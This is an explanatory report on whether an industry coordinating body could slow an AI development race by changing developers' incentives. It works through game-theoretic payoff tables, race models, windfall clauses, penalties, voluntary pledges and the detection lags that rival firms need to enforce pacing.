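# Can an industry body reduce the risk of an AI race by changing developers' incentives?

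## Why AI developers race and what an industry body could change

An AI race is a competition in which developers gain by being first and can get there faster by taking less care. The main competitors are the frontier developers, the companies building the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A developer that would prefer to move carefully may still hurry because it expects its rivals to hurry. One proposed remedy is a coordinating body, a voluntary or compulsory organisation of competing developers that sets or monitors common rules of conduct. To slow a race, such a body has to change what developers gain by hurrying, what they lose by taking care, or how they expect their rivals to behave.

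In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition on the premise that no laboratory could realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On 12 September, the leaders of Anthropic, SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). They called this pacing, which here means advancing AI capabilities no faster than safety work can keep up with. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky disagreed that companies couldn't slow down alone, saying "It is their company. They could just stop," in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

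### The race as a game

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, shows what happens to a developer that stops racing. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between care and rushing. Each developer's payoff is what it gains or loses from the combination of both choices. The first number in each cell below is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
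|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 from care and 4 from rushing. If B rushes, A gets 0 from care and 1 from rushing. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both rush and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if both were careful, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Joint rushing is also an equilibrium, meaning that no developer gains by changing only its own choice. If one developer switches to care alone, it drops from 1 to 0 and its rival rises from 1 to 4. Promises don't help, because even if A fully believes B's promise of care, A still gets more by rushing.

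Suppose the lone rusher's payoff falls from 4 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same. Against a careful rival, a developer now gets 3 from taking care and 2 from rushing. Against a rival who rushes, it still gets 0 from taking care and 1 from rushing. The game has become a stag hunt, in which each developer does best by matching the other, so joint care and joint rushing are both equilibria. Which one they reach depends on trust. With these payoffs, A should take care if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same, so two developers who both want joint care can still end up rushing if neither is confident enough in the other.

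A penalty for rushing can make care the better choice whatever a rival does, so developers don't have to trust each other. With a penalty of 1.5 added to the original table, rushing against a careful rival yields 2.5, less than the 3 from care, and rushing against another rusher yields −0.5, less than the 0 from care. Any penalty above 1 would have this effect if it were certain. If the body catches only some of those who rush, a penalty of 1.5 must be applied more than two-thirds of the time to have the same effect.

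### Which game are developers in?

Axios calls the laboratories' position a classic prisoner's dilemma, and many people who write about AI races assume the same. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute this for states competing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as able as the best humans in every field. They use almost the same table, with 2 in place of 1 for joint racing, to show how advocates of racing see the payoffs, then argue that those payoffs are wrong. A race raises the chance of catastrophes that would also hit the winner, such as losing control of the system or provoking a preventive war, and winning may not bring the domination that advocates expect. They grant that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but a state can influence whether its opponent races, and racing makes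 that much more likely. If all this is right, the states face something close to a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

The payoffs could also be worse for cooperation than a prisoner's dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which each player gets 2 in a round where both rush and only 1 in a round where both are careful. Game theorists call this ordering Deadlock, and it gives players no reason to agree to cooperate. Joint care becomes the better outcome only when the risk that builds up over the whole race is counted. Two players who are always careful expect 59 each, while two who always rush expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so joint care is better once the chance of disaster passes about 13 per cent. That threshold is specific to the game and is not a forecast about AI, but developers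 who think the danger is small enough would similarly see no point in a coordinating body.

Anthropic has described its own preferences in terms that fit a stag hunt. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, the company expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so in a way that everyone could verify. It also calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever carries on while others pause could inherit the lead. The two statements fit together if verification lowers the 4, the payoff for rushing while others hold back. A developer that rushes in secret keeps the whole advantage, but if its rivals catch it early, they soon rush too. Anthropic's statement is weak evidence of what it would do, since a company loses nothing by announcing that it would cooperate under conditions that do not yet exist, but it does identify the payoff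 that an industry body would have to change. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), also allows for both racing and restraint. A rival's progress cuts a developer's profit, yet a shared interest in avoiding disaster can make both hold back.

### Why ordinary incentives may not be enough

Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, but they generally don't compete by skipping safety work. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue that this is because companies in established industries bear more of the consequences of their own failures. Customers avoid unsafe products, courts award damages and regulators set minimum requirements, which together limit how far companies can cut safety to get ahead. The three researchers, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, give reasons to think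 that each of these pressures is weaker in AI.

Customers can reward developers for taking care only if they can recognise it. Buyers cannot inspect a neural network for safety, just as airline passengers cannot inspect flight software, and often even the network's developer cannot explain its decisions. Accidents would eventually show which systems were unsafe, but waiting for them is a poor approach if the harm is irreversible. Developers may also misjudge their own systems, and an overconfident company will underinvest in safety without intending to.

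Liability works badly when the harm falls on people who aren't the customer or is spread too thinly to trace. A biased tool for predicting reoffending hurts the accused, but the customer is the court system. If AI-generated material erodes trust in everything people read online, there is no obvious company to sue. Liability also works badly for very large harms, because a company can lose no more than it owns. A disaster that costs society a hundred times what the developer is worth costs the developer no more than one that bankrupts it.

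Askell and colleagues wrote when little regulation was aimed at AI. They expected good rules to be hard to write, because officials would need detailed technical knowledge, companies could move to another country, and the technology might change faster than the rules. They also worried about sudden progress. If one system could put its developer years ahead, customer feedback and lawsuits would come too late to matter. The race would also be close to a single decisive round, with little chance to reward a rival for being careful or retaliate if it wasn't. The researchers reasoned about incentives and gave examples, but they did not measure how much care developers took. They also treated companies as if they cared only about profit, which they do not believe but chose as a worst case.

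### Competition as a reward for safety

There is a serious argument that competition can instead encourage care. According to *Two Anthropics*, a commentary on the company, Anthropic's founders started from two claims. The first was that powerful AI would arrive whether or not safety-minded laboratories reached the frontier, so those laboratories had to stay there. The second was that competition on safety would then lead rivals to improve in a "race to the top". Suppose that support from customers, recruits or investors adds a premium to a careful developer's payoff in the table. A premium above 1 has the same effect as a penalty above 1, making care the better choice whatever the rival does, even without a coordinating body.

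In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, without waiting for other developers to do the same, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would follow, the Associated Press reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026). But letting evaluators in probably does little to reduce a developer's lead. Limiting the pace of progress would reduce it more, and for that step Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for coordination among companies with government help rather than counting on others to follow one company's example.

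The premium for care also depends on people being able to tell which developers are careful. This is hard to do, which also weakens ordinary market pressure. Nick Reese, a former technology official at the US Department of Homeland Security, told the Associated Press that the public tolerates significant failures from AI but would not tolerate crashes from airlines. If Reese is right, the premium is currently small. *Two Anthropics* goes further, describing the race-to-the-top claim as in conflict with Anthropic's own commercial growth, which had raised its valuation to $380 billion by February 2026.

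Askell and colleagues also question how much being first is worth. Later entrants can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait for the rules to settle, and some of the business studies the researchers cite find that latecomers often do better. Where that holds, the 4 in the table is smaller even without any intervention. The researchers say their analysis covers the more pessimistic cases, in which going first brings at least a moderate advantage.

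### What a coordinating body can change

Their account of cooperation turns on one inequality. Let p be the probability that A gives to B taking care. Call A's payoffs a when both are careful, b when A alone is careful, c when A alone rushes and d when both rush. A should take care if

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Each of the five quantities corresponds to a factor that favours cooperation. High trust means a high p, and shared upside means a high a (3 in the table above). Low exposure means that b (0) is not too low, and low advantage means that c (4) is not too high. Shared downside means a low d, so everyone does badly if they all rush, which strengthens the case for care.

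In the stag hunt, where c is 2, the inequality holds when p is above one half. Raising a from 3 to 4 lowers the required trust to one third. Raising b by only half a point has the same effect, because b and d are the payoffs a developer gets if its rival rushes, and they start only one point apart. In the original prisoner's dilemma, the inequality reduces to 3p > 3p + 1, which is false at any level of trust.

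OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a plain-language companion to the paper, gives everyday examples of low advantage and low exposure. Advantage is low for a maker of USB connectors, which has little to gain by departing from the standard because its product would not fit most devices. Exposure was low for electronics firms that had to give up lead solder to sell in the European Union, because a competitor that kept using it was no threat to them there. Companies that cooperate in this sense agree to take adequate precautions but remain free to compete on everything else.

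A coordinating body has six main ways of acting on these numbers.

- It can inform. Pooled reports of accidents and test results may persuade members that joint rushing is worse than they thought, which lowers the 1.
- It can monitor. Inspection raises p if the rival really is careful, and it lowers the 4, because competitors who learn of a breach early can respond before the lead grows.
- It can set standards. A shared definition of care lets members tell a breach from a disagreement, which supports p, and shared tests make care cheaper, which raises the 3. If customers or governments insist on the standard, the 4 falls and the 0 rises.
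- It can penalise. Fines or loss of membership lower both payoffs from rushing, the 4 and the 1.
- It can share gains. Suppose that a lone rusher must hand 1.5 to its careful rival: the 4 becomes 2.5, the 0 becomes 1.5, and care is the better choice in both columns.
- It can convene. Meetings raise p and may do nothing else.

Meeting and exchanging information are among the easiest things for voluntary groups to do, and they mainly build trust. That can be enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma it achieves nothing until something else lowers the payoff for defecting while the other side cooperates (4) below the payoff for mutual cooperation (3). Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, adds joint safety testing and pooled resources to the list of useful cooperation, and warns that fear of antitrust law, which prohibits agreements between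 competitors that restrict competition, may deter companies from cooperating even when doing so is plainly beneficial.

Existing industry bodies differ in how many of these powers they hold. A trade association brings its members together, informs them and represents their common interests. It may adopt a code of conduct, but membership is usually voluntary, so a company that dislikes the code can leave. A standards body writes technical specifications and generally relies on someone else to make companies follow them. Companies have their own reason to follow the USB connector specification, because a connector that departs from it won't fit. AI safety has no such check, because a model whose developer skimped on testing will run in a customer's software as well as any other.

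A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-run, industry-funded body that makes and enforces binding rules under government supervision. One example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American brokerage firms must join and which the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. Of the three types, it is the only one designed to impose penalties. Askell and colleagues suggest that the backing of a public regulator may explain why observers rate America's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations above Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety programme.

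Even a body with strong powers has trouble with an outsider, a developer that does not belong to it or is beyond its reach. If the penalty of 1.5 applies only to A, and B, the outsider, rushes, A still does better by taking care, so A gets 0 and B gets 4. If A had never joined, both would have rushed and A would have got 1. A developer that foresees this will stay out of a voluntary body, and a government that foresees it will hesitate to set up a compulsory one. In the essay that Berkowitz quotes, Amodei conceded a version of this point about China, that democracies can slow down only as much as their companies' lead over authoritarian rivals allows.

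## Simple race models: when penalties, pledges and shared gains work

The tables above used invented payoffs. Researchers have also built models that derive payoffs from more basic features of a race, such as how much speed a developer gains by cutting corners and how likely a disaster then becomes. They can use these models to calculate how large a penalty must be, or how much of the prize developers must share, to make being careful the better choice.

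### Skill, risk and the winner's care

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this kind, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus safety, wins. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level, which is the probability that its project avoids disaster. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.4 therefore has a 60 per cent chance of causing one.

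Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. The value of losing depends on enmity, which is how much a team minds a rival winning. At an enmity of 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's skill and the best team leads the runner-up by 0.4. The runner-up can win only by setting its safety more than 0.4 below the leader's. With enmity at 1, it gets nothing from losing, so it will do this whenever it can. The leader therefore cuts its own safety to 0.4, and the runner-up can't overtake it because safety can't go below 0. With enmity at 0.5, the leader can keep its safety at 0.8, since the runner-up then gets 0.4 from losing and at most 0.4 from overtaking. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum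 of 1.

If each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the researchers' formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

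Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and adding teams usually raises it. With more teams, each has a smaller chance of winning at its current safety level, so it has less to lose by cutting safety. The leader is also less likely to be far ahead. But adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team rarely beats many rivals.

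The researchers were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. Teams are safest when nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own. When skills are public, close rivals know the race is close, and the leader cuts safety to stay in front. Public knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill brings little reward. A coordinating body that published its members' capability results might therefore make a close race worse. But the model covers only information about skill, not about whether a rival is taking care, and the result may differ when rivals can respond over time, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

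*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also suggests that the number of competing companies matters. In its model, each company decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any company wipes out what all of them have at stake, while arriving early improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize. The chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two companies, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. A common rule, set to maximise the companies' joint payoff, would cut the chance to 6 per cent. Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and tuned the contest so that three companies would race at an assumed speed. The figures therefore illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast.

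Gan also tests something like a safety standard. If every company has to use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 per cent, the risk falls from 75 to about 54 per cent. It would fall further if the companies didn't respond by racing faster, which they do because the standard doesn't reduce the prize for arriving early. Restraint by one company reduces the risk much less than a rule that binds them all.

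### Sharing the prize

An industry body that shared gains would make losing the race less painful, which means lower enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The best-known proposal is the windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to give away a large part of any extreme profits. In *The Windfall Clause* (2019), O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues suggested a schedule that works like an income tax. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent on profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on anything above that. With profits of $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion, it would owe about $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profits.

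Signing early is cheap because such profits are unlikely. For a company with a 1 per cent chance of reaching that $5 trillion by 2060, O'Keefe and colleagues estimate an expected cost of about $649 million in present value, about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They designed the clause mainly to spread the benefits of AI and to help people who lose their jobs to it, not to slow a race.

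*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to the race model. If the leader again has a lead of 0.4, and enmity is 1, then without a clause it chooses a safety level of 0.4 and expects a payoff of 0.4, while the runner-up expects nothing. If both have promised half the prize to good causes, and each values a donation at 80 per cent of what the money would be worth in its own hands, a successful project is worth 0.9 to the winner (0.5 kept and 0.4 from the donation) and 0.4 to the loser. Because the loser now gains from the winner's success, the leader can raise its safety to 0.72 without being overtaken. The chance of disaster falls from 60 to 28 per cent. The leader's expected payoff rises to 0.65 and the runner-up's to 0.29, so both gain by signing.

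A pledge must be large to reduce the risk much. In this example, complete safety requires a pledge of about 65 per cent of the prize. A pledge of a tenth, roughly what O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule would take from the $5 trillion, lowers the risk only from 60 to about 56 per cent. The pledge must also be large in Gan's equations, where companies would have to give up two-thirds of the prize to lower the risk in a three-way race from 75 to 49 per cent. A clause that seems generous enough to be fair could therefore be far too small to change how companies race.

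Bova and colleagues find that companies have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous, because they have more to gain from making it safe. They also find that a company that learns it is ahead may want to weaken the clause but will rarely prefer to have none. These results depend on two conditions that would be hard to meet. Every competitor must sign before the clause takes effect, which protects signatories from being undercut but lets any competitor block it by refusing. Signatories must also believe that the winner will pay, although a company with profits that large might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Competition law could also be an obstacle. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, which advises on drafting the clause under English law, recommends that industry bodies refrain from loudly encouraging developers to sign.

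### A race run in rounds

Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their safety once and earn nothing until the end. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, spread the race over many rounds, in which developers also earn money along the way. Two developers share a market worth b per round in proportion to their speed. A careful developer pays a cost c and moves at speed 1, while one that rushes pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, s. In each round, A earns:

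| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| A rushes | sb/(s + 1) | b/2 |

The race takes W rounds at the careful speed and W/s rounds at the faster one. Whoever finishes first wins a prize, B, and developers who finish together split it. The prize adds an average of B/2W per round for each of two careful developers, sB/2W for each of two that rush, and sB/W for one that rushes alone. A careful developer facing a rusher gets none of it. A developer that always rushes suffers a disaster with probability r and loses everything, so its expected payoff is multiplied by 1 − r. The full model includes a chance that others discover a rusher, who then loses that round's income. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studies penalties and rewards using a simpler version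 without this chance of discovery.

Suppose that care costs 1, the market is worth 4 per round, rushing makes a developer 50 per cent faster, and the prize is 10,000 after 100 rounds at the careful speed. A's average payoffs per round are then:

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 51 | 0.6 |
| A rushes | 152.4 × (1 − r) | 77 × (1 − r) |

Almost all of this comes from the prize. Two careful developers each get 50 per round from it and only 1 from the market.

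As the probability of disaster rises, the race passes through all three games described earlier. Below about 0.34 it is Deadlock, since both developers do better if both rush than if both are careful. From 0.34 to about 0.67 it is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 0.67 joint care becomes an equilibrium and the game is a stag hunt. Joint rushing also remains an equilibrium until the probability passes 0.99, because a careful developer gets so little against a rusher. A developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or to rush should choose care only when the probability is above about 0.78.

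That last threshold matters most in Han and colleagues' model, which doesn't assume that developers work out their best move. Instead, a population of 100 developers tend to copy whoever is doing better, and they usually settle on care only above 0.78. Between 0.34 and 0.78, which the researchers call the dilemma zone, they drift into rushing even though everyone would be better off careful. In short races with more than two developers, the zone grows to include all the higher probabilities, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one rusher, who then wins.

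### Deterrence and reassurance

Suppose the probability of disaster is 0.5, in the middle of the range where the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that rushes now gets 76.2 if its rival is careful and 38.5 if its rival rushes too. A careful developer still gets 51 if its rival is careful and 0.6 if its rival rushes. A coordinating body can change the game by fining developers that rush. The effect depends on the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

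An expected penalty above 25.2 per round deters a developer from rushing when its rival is careful, because it lowers the payoff from rushing from 76.2 to less than the 51 the developer would get from care. Joint care then becomes an equilibrium. But joint rushing also remains an equilibrium until the penalty exceeds 37.9. With a penalty of 30, for example, a developer that expects its rival to rush gets 8.5 from rushing and only 0.6 from care, so two developers that are already rushing will carry on and pay the fines.

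With penalties between 25.2 and 37.9, developers also need reassurance about their rivals. At a penalty of 30, a developer should be careful only if it is at least 62 per cent confident that its rival will be. A body could raise that confidence through inspections, or by having everyone slow down on the same day. A larger fine is a poor substitute because a careful developer whose rival breaks the rules still gets 0.6, however large the fine.

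Compensation would directly help a careful developer whose rival rushes. Suppose the body fines every rusher 26 per round and gives a lone rusher's fine to its careful rival. If its rival rushes, a developer now gets 26.6 from being careful and 12.5 from rushing. If its rival is careful, the developer gets 51 from being careful and 50.2 from rushing. Being careful is the better choice in both cases, with a fine well below the 37.9 needed without compensation.

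The timing of the fines also matters. If the body catches half of those who rush, the fines must be twice the expected penalty. If it collects them only after the race, they must double again, because half of the rushers will have had a disaster and lost everything. Fines collected this late would have to total about 10,100 per developer to remove the joint-rushing equilibrium. That is more than the whole prize, and two rushers would each have won only half of it. Penalties this large can work only if the body imposes them during the race.

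### Penalties, rewards and pledges between developers

Han and colleagues study sanctions that developers impose on each other, which slow developers down rather than fine them. A careful developer can slow down a rival that rushed in the previous round, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, but loses some of its own speed. It can instead speed up a careful rival by sharing knowledge or staff, but this also slows down the developer that shares them.

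Penalties reduce rushing across much of the dilemma zone. Strong penalties can work even when they slow the punisher as much as the rusher. If they slow both enough to halt the race, taking care becomes the better strategy throughout the zone, since nobody will reach the prize. In ordinary cooperation problems, by contrast, punishment helps only if the punisher loses little by imposing it.

Rewards have to be more efficient, because they help only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. In the example above, giving up 1.5 units of speed to add 3 to a careful rival's speed would lower the 0.78 threshold to about 0.44. But careful developers do better still by accepting rewards and giving none, so those who give rewards remain rare. They help careful development spread before they are outcompeted, but when developers can use both rewards and punishments, punishment tends to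 prevail. A central body could avoid this free-riding by requiring every member to contribute to the rewards.

In the model from *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), developers choose whether to accept sanctions. Before the race, two developers can promise each other to be careful, and the promise takes effect only if both make it. A developer that makes the promise and then rushes faces punishment from its partner or an outside institution. One that refuses can rush without punishment, but a rival that wanted an agreement will then rush too. Refusing therefore doesn't provide the head start over a careful rival that made rushing attractive.

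The pledges work well in this model. When the risk of disaster is low, most developers openly refuse to sign, and they rush. When the risk is in the lower part of the dilemma zone, most sign, keep their word and punish those who don't. At still higher risk, they are careful even without a pledge. Pledges work less well when punishment is weak, because some developers then sign and cheat.

How this would work among several companies is less clear. If a pledge took effect only when everyone signed, one refusal would cancel it for everyone. If it took effect without everyone, a company that refused would get the head start that the two-player version prevents. Han and colleagues expect larger races to give similar results but leave pledges among groups to later work.

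### When rules slow low-risk work

Penalties can also do harm. With a disaster probability of 0.2, two developers that rush get a payoff of 61.6 each per round, while two careful ones get 51. A penalty heavy enough to enforce care would lower each developer's payoff by 10.6 per round. The 2020 and 2021 papers by Han and his co-authors call this over-regulation and give it as their main reason for preferring rewards or voluntary pledges when a technology's risk is unknown. Rewards don't punish low-risk rushing, and pledges let developers opt out of care when the risk doesn't justify it. When the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medical products, the 2020 paper favours penalties.

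The argument is weaker for a technology that could harm the public. These models measure welfare by what developers earn, and a rusher that causes a disaster loses only its own winnings. Suppose each disaster also did harm worth 53 per round to other people, about as much as a careful developer earns. At a disaster probability of 0.2, the expected harm would cancel the whole gain from rushing. The catastrophes that worry AI developers would presumably do many times more damage to others, so rushing would be good for society only at very low probabilities of disaster.

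The length of the race matters too. If the prize is so distant that the income from each round outweighs it, careful developers usually do better than those who rush. In such long races, Han and colleagues find that developers are more cautious than is good for them and that less monitoring can raise welfare. Frontier developers that expect a decisive advantage within a few years are closer to being in a short race. A company that expects decades of ordinary competition would have less need for an industry body to slow it down.

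### Uneven networks of firms

In the models so far, any developer may compete with any other, but real companies have particular rivals, and some have many more than others. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulated the same race on networks of up to about a thousand firms, where each firm competes with its neighbours and may copy them. The results barely changed on a regular grid, where all firms have the same number of neighbours. On networks where a few firms had very many links, rushing became much less common in the dilemma zone but did not disappear.

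The well-connected firms tended to be careful in short races, and others copied them. In the model, making the best-connected firms permanently careful sharply reduced rushing across the network, and doing the same to less-connected firms made little further difference. This suggests that an industry body might need to recruit only the most influential companies.

But this effect depends on how the model calculates payoffs. It adds up what a firm earns against every neighbour, so well-connected firms earn more and others copy them more. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each firm's payoff by its number of neighbours, the benefit of an uneven network almost vanished. The few frontier companies also compete directly with one another, so they resemble the original model more than a network of a thousand firms around a few hubs. The network result may be more relevant to the many smaller companies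 that follow the leaders.

### What the models assume

Each of these models assumes that being first brings a large prize and that taking care slows a developer down, so none of them shows that AI developers are in a race. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, notes that existing models mostly study winner-takes-all races, and that AI development need not follow that pattern if markets and institutions favour cooperation. If safety work also improved products, or if latecomers could share the profits, smaller penalties would be enough.

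The models also assume that developers know the probability of disaster and agree on it. In the worked example, a developer that puts the probability at 0.2 is in Deadlock, while one in the same race that puts it at 0.8 is in a stag hunt. A body whose members disagreed this much would first have to persuade some of them that the race was a problem.

Who suffers from a disaster also matters. In the worked example, a high enough risk makes rushing unattractive because the rusher bears the loss. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) describes Tan's extension of Armstrong and colleagues' work, in which a disaster hurts the leader and the follower equally. The loss, however large, then cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Players can end up racing even when the expected value is negative, so agreement about the danger would not be enough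 to stop them.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lists further simplifications in its model that many simple models share. There are only two players, both countries, and they don't respond to each other as the race unfolds. The race ends when one of them wins, although in reality a loser might carry on and cause a disaster later. Han and colleagues allow one kind of response, a strategy that starts careful and then copies the rival's previous move. In a short race this strategy makes almost no difference, because a rusher's head start in the first round is enough to win the whole prize.

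## Models of a continuing race: when rivals can hold each other to a slower pace

Retaliation is a stronger deterrent in a continuing race than in a short one, because a developer that speeds up is still competing and earning when its rivals respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models a race with no finish line in which two firms can change speed at any moment.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

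Each firm chooses a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, full speed, and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and public institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed speed g, less than 1. The risk depends only on the capability of the leader, the more capable firm. There is no risk while the leader is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard, or rate at which disasters arrive, may grow with the leader's distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

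In this model, a firm's profit at each moment is e^(αx − βy), where x is its own capability and y is its rival's. Profit rises at rate α with the firm's own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r. Pacing means advancing at speed g along the safety threshold, which carries no risk in the model.

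Racing instead of pacing adds 1 − g to a firm's speed. If one firm does this alone, its profit grows faster by (1 − g)α. If both do it, each loses some of the gain to its rival's progress, and their profits grow faster by only (1 − g)(α − β). The hazard is the same in both cases, because it depends only on the leader. Comparing the hazard with these two gains gives Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem:

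| Effective hazard | Always racing | Permanent joint pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |
| Between the two values | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above (1 − g)α | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the actual risks. If the actual hazard is constant above the threshold, the effective hazard is equal to it.

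In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1, r is 3 and g is 0.5, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 and each firm has to pick one speed and keep it forever. Their formulas then give A these payoffs, measured per unit of its initial profit:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 0.400 | 0.256 |
| A races | 0.417 | 0.345 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, but A gets 0.417 only if B keeps pacing while A speeds up. If B sees A speed up and immediately does the same, A gets 0.345, so A does better to keep pacing. B's ability to respond makes the game closer to a stag hunt.

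Joint racing is still an equilibrium, and a firm can't escape it alone. Fudenberg and Koh consider a leader that is 0.1 units of capability ahead and exactly on the safety threshold, while its rival races whatever happens. At a hazard of 0.9, the leader gets 0.340 if it paces until the rival catches up and then races too, and 0.345 if it races from the start. Pacing gives the leader a short period without risk but loses it the lead, which is worth slightly more at this hazard. Above a hazard of 1.0, the safe period is worth more than the lead, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium.

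When the hazard is below 0.5, a promise to retaliate can't sustain permanent pacing. Either firm can guarantee itself the joint-racing payoff by racing, and that payoff is higher than the one from pacing. The firms are in Deadlock, where neither has a reason to slow down.

Fudenberg and Koh describe two ways for firms to hold each other to the slower pace. The first is a threat to race forever once either firm breaks the agreement. The second allows recovery. A firm that has fallen behind races until it catches up while the leader waits, and then both return to the slower pace. Since no lead lasts, firms have little reason to build one. This kind of agreement could survive a single breach, which matters because AI companies might break a rule by accident or disagree about what it requires.

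Recovery works only if the firms aren't too far above the threshold. Capabilities already above it keep creating risk during a pause, while profits stop growing. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the formulas imply that two tied firms prefer racing to pausing once they are about 0.06 units above the threshold, which they reach 0.12 units of time after crossing it. If a coordinating body were founded after that point, neither firm would want the pause it offered.

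### How long a breach can stay hidden

The analysis so far has assumed that each firm can always see its rival's capability. Real developers use new models internally before releasing them, and outsiders may not know how good those models are. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a monitoring lag, the time between a developer breaking an agreement and its rivals finding out. In their version, a new model stays hidden for a time L and is then released. At release, the rival sees it, and it begins to earn money and create risk.

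Suppose a firm secretly speeds up. Its first faster model comes out after a time L, and the rival starts racing only then. The rival's faster models take another L to reach the market. By that time the cheat has built a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps for as long as the race continues.

With a constant hazard h, the value of cheating works out as

1/a − (1/a − 1/b)e^(−aL), where a = r − α + βg + h and b = r − α + β + h.

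If L is zero this equals 1/b, the value of joint racing. As L grows it approaches 1/a, the value of racing against a rival that never responds. Firms can sustain pacing as long as cheating is worth no more than the 0.400 they get from pacing. At a hazard of 0.9, cheating is worth 0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L), which reaches 0.400 when L is about 0.61. The same calculation for other hazards gives:

| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
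|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |

Pacing cannot survive any detection lag if the hazard is below 0.5, but can survive any lag if the hazard is 1.0 or higher. Rivals can tolerate slower detection when the hazard is higher because a developer that cheats is also exposed to the danger. At a hazard of 0.9 and a lag of 0.61, a cheat's profit is 84 per cent above the pacing level by the time its rival's faster models come out, but there is a 42 per cent chance that a disaster has already ended the race. At a hazard of 0.6, detection has to be about seven times as fast. Developers who think the risk is modest would therefore need much closer monitoring than those who think it is high.

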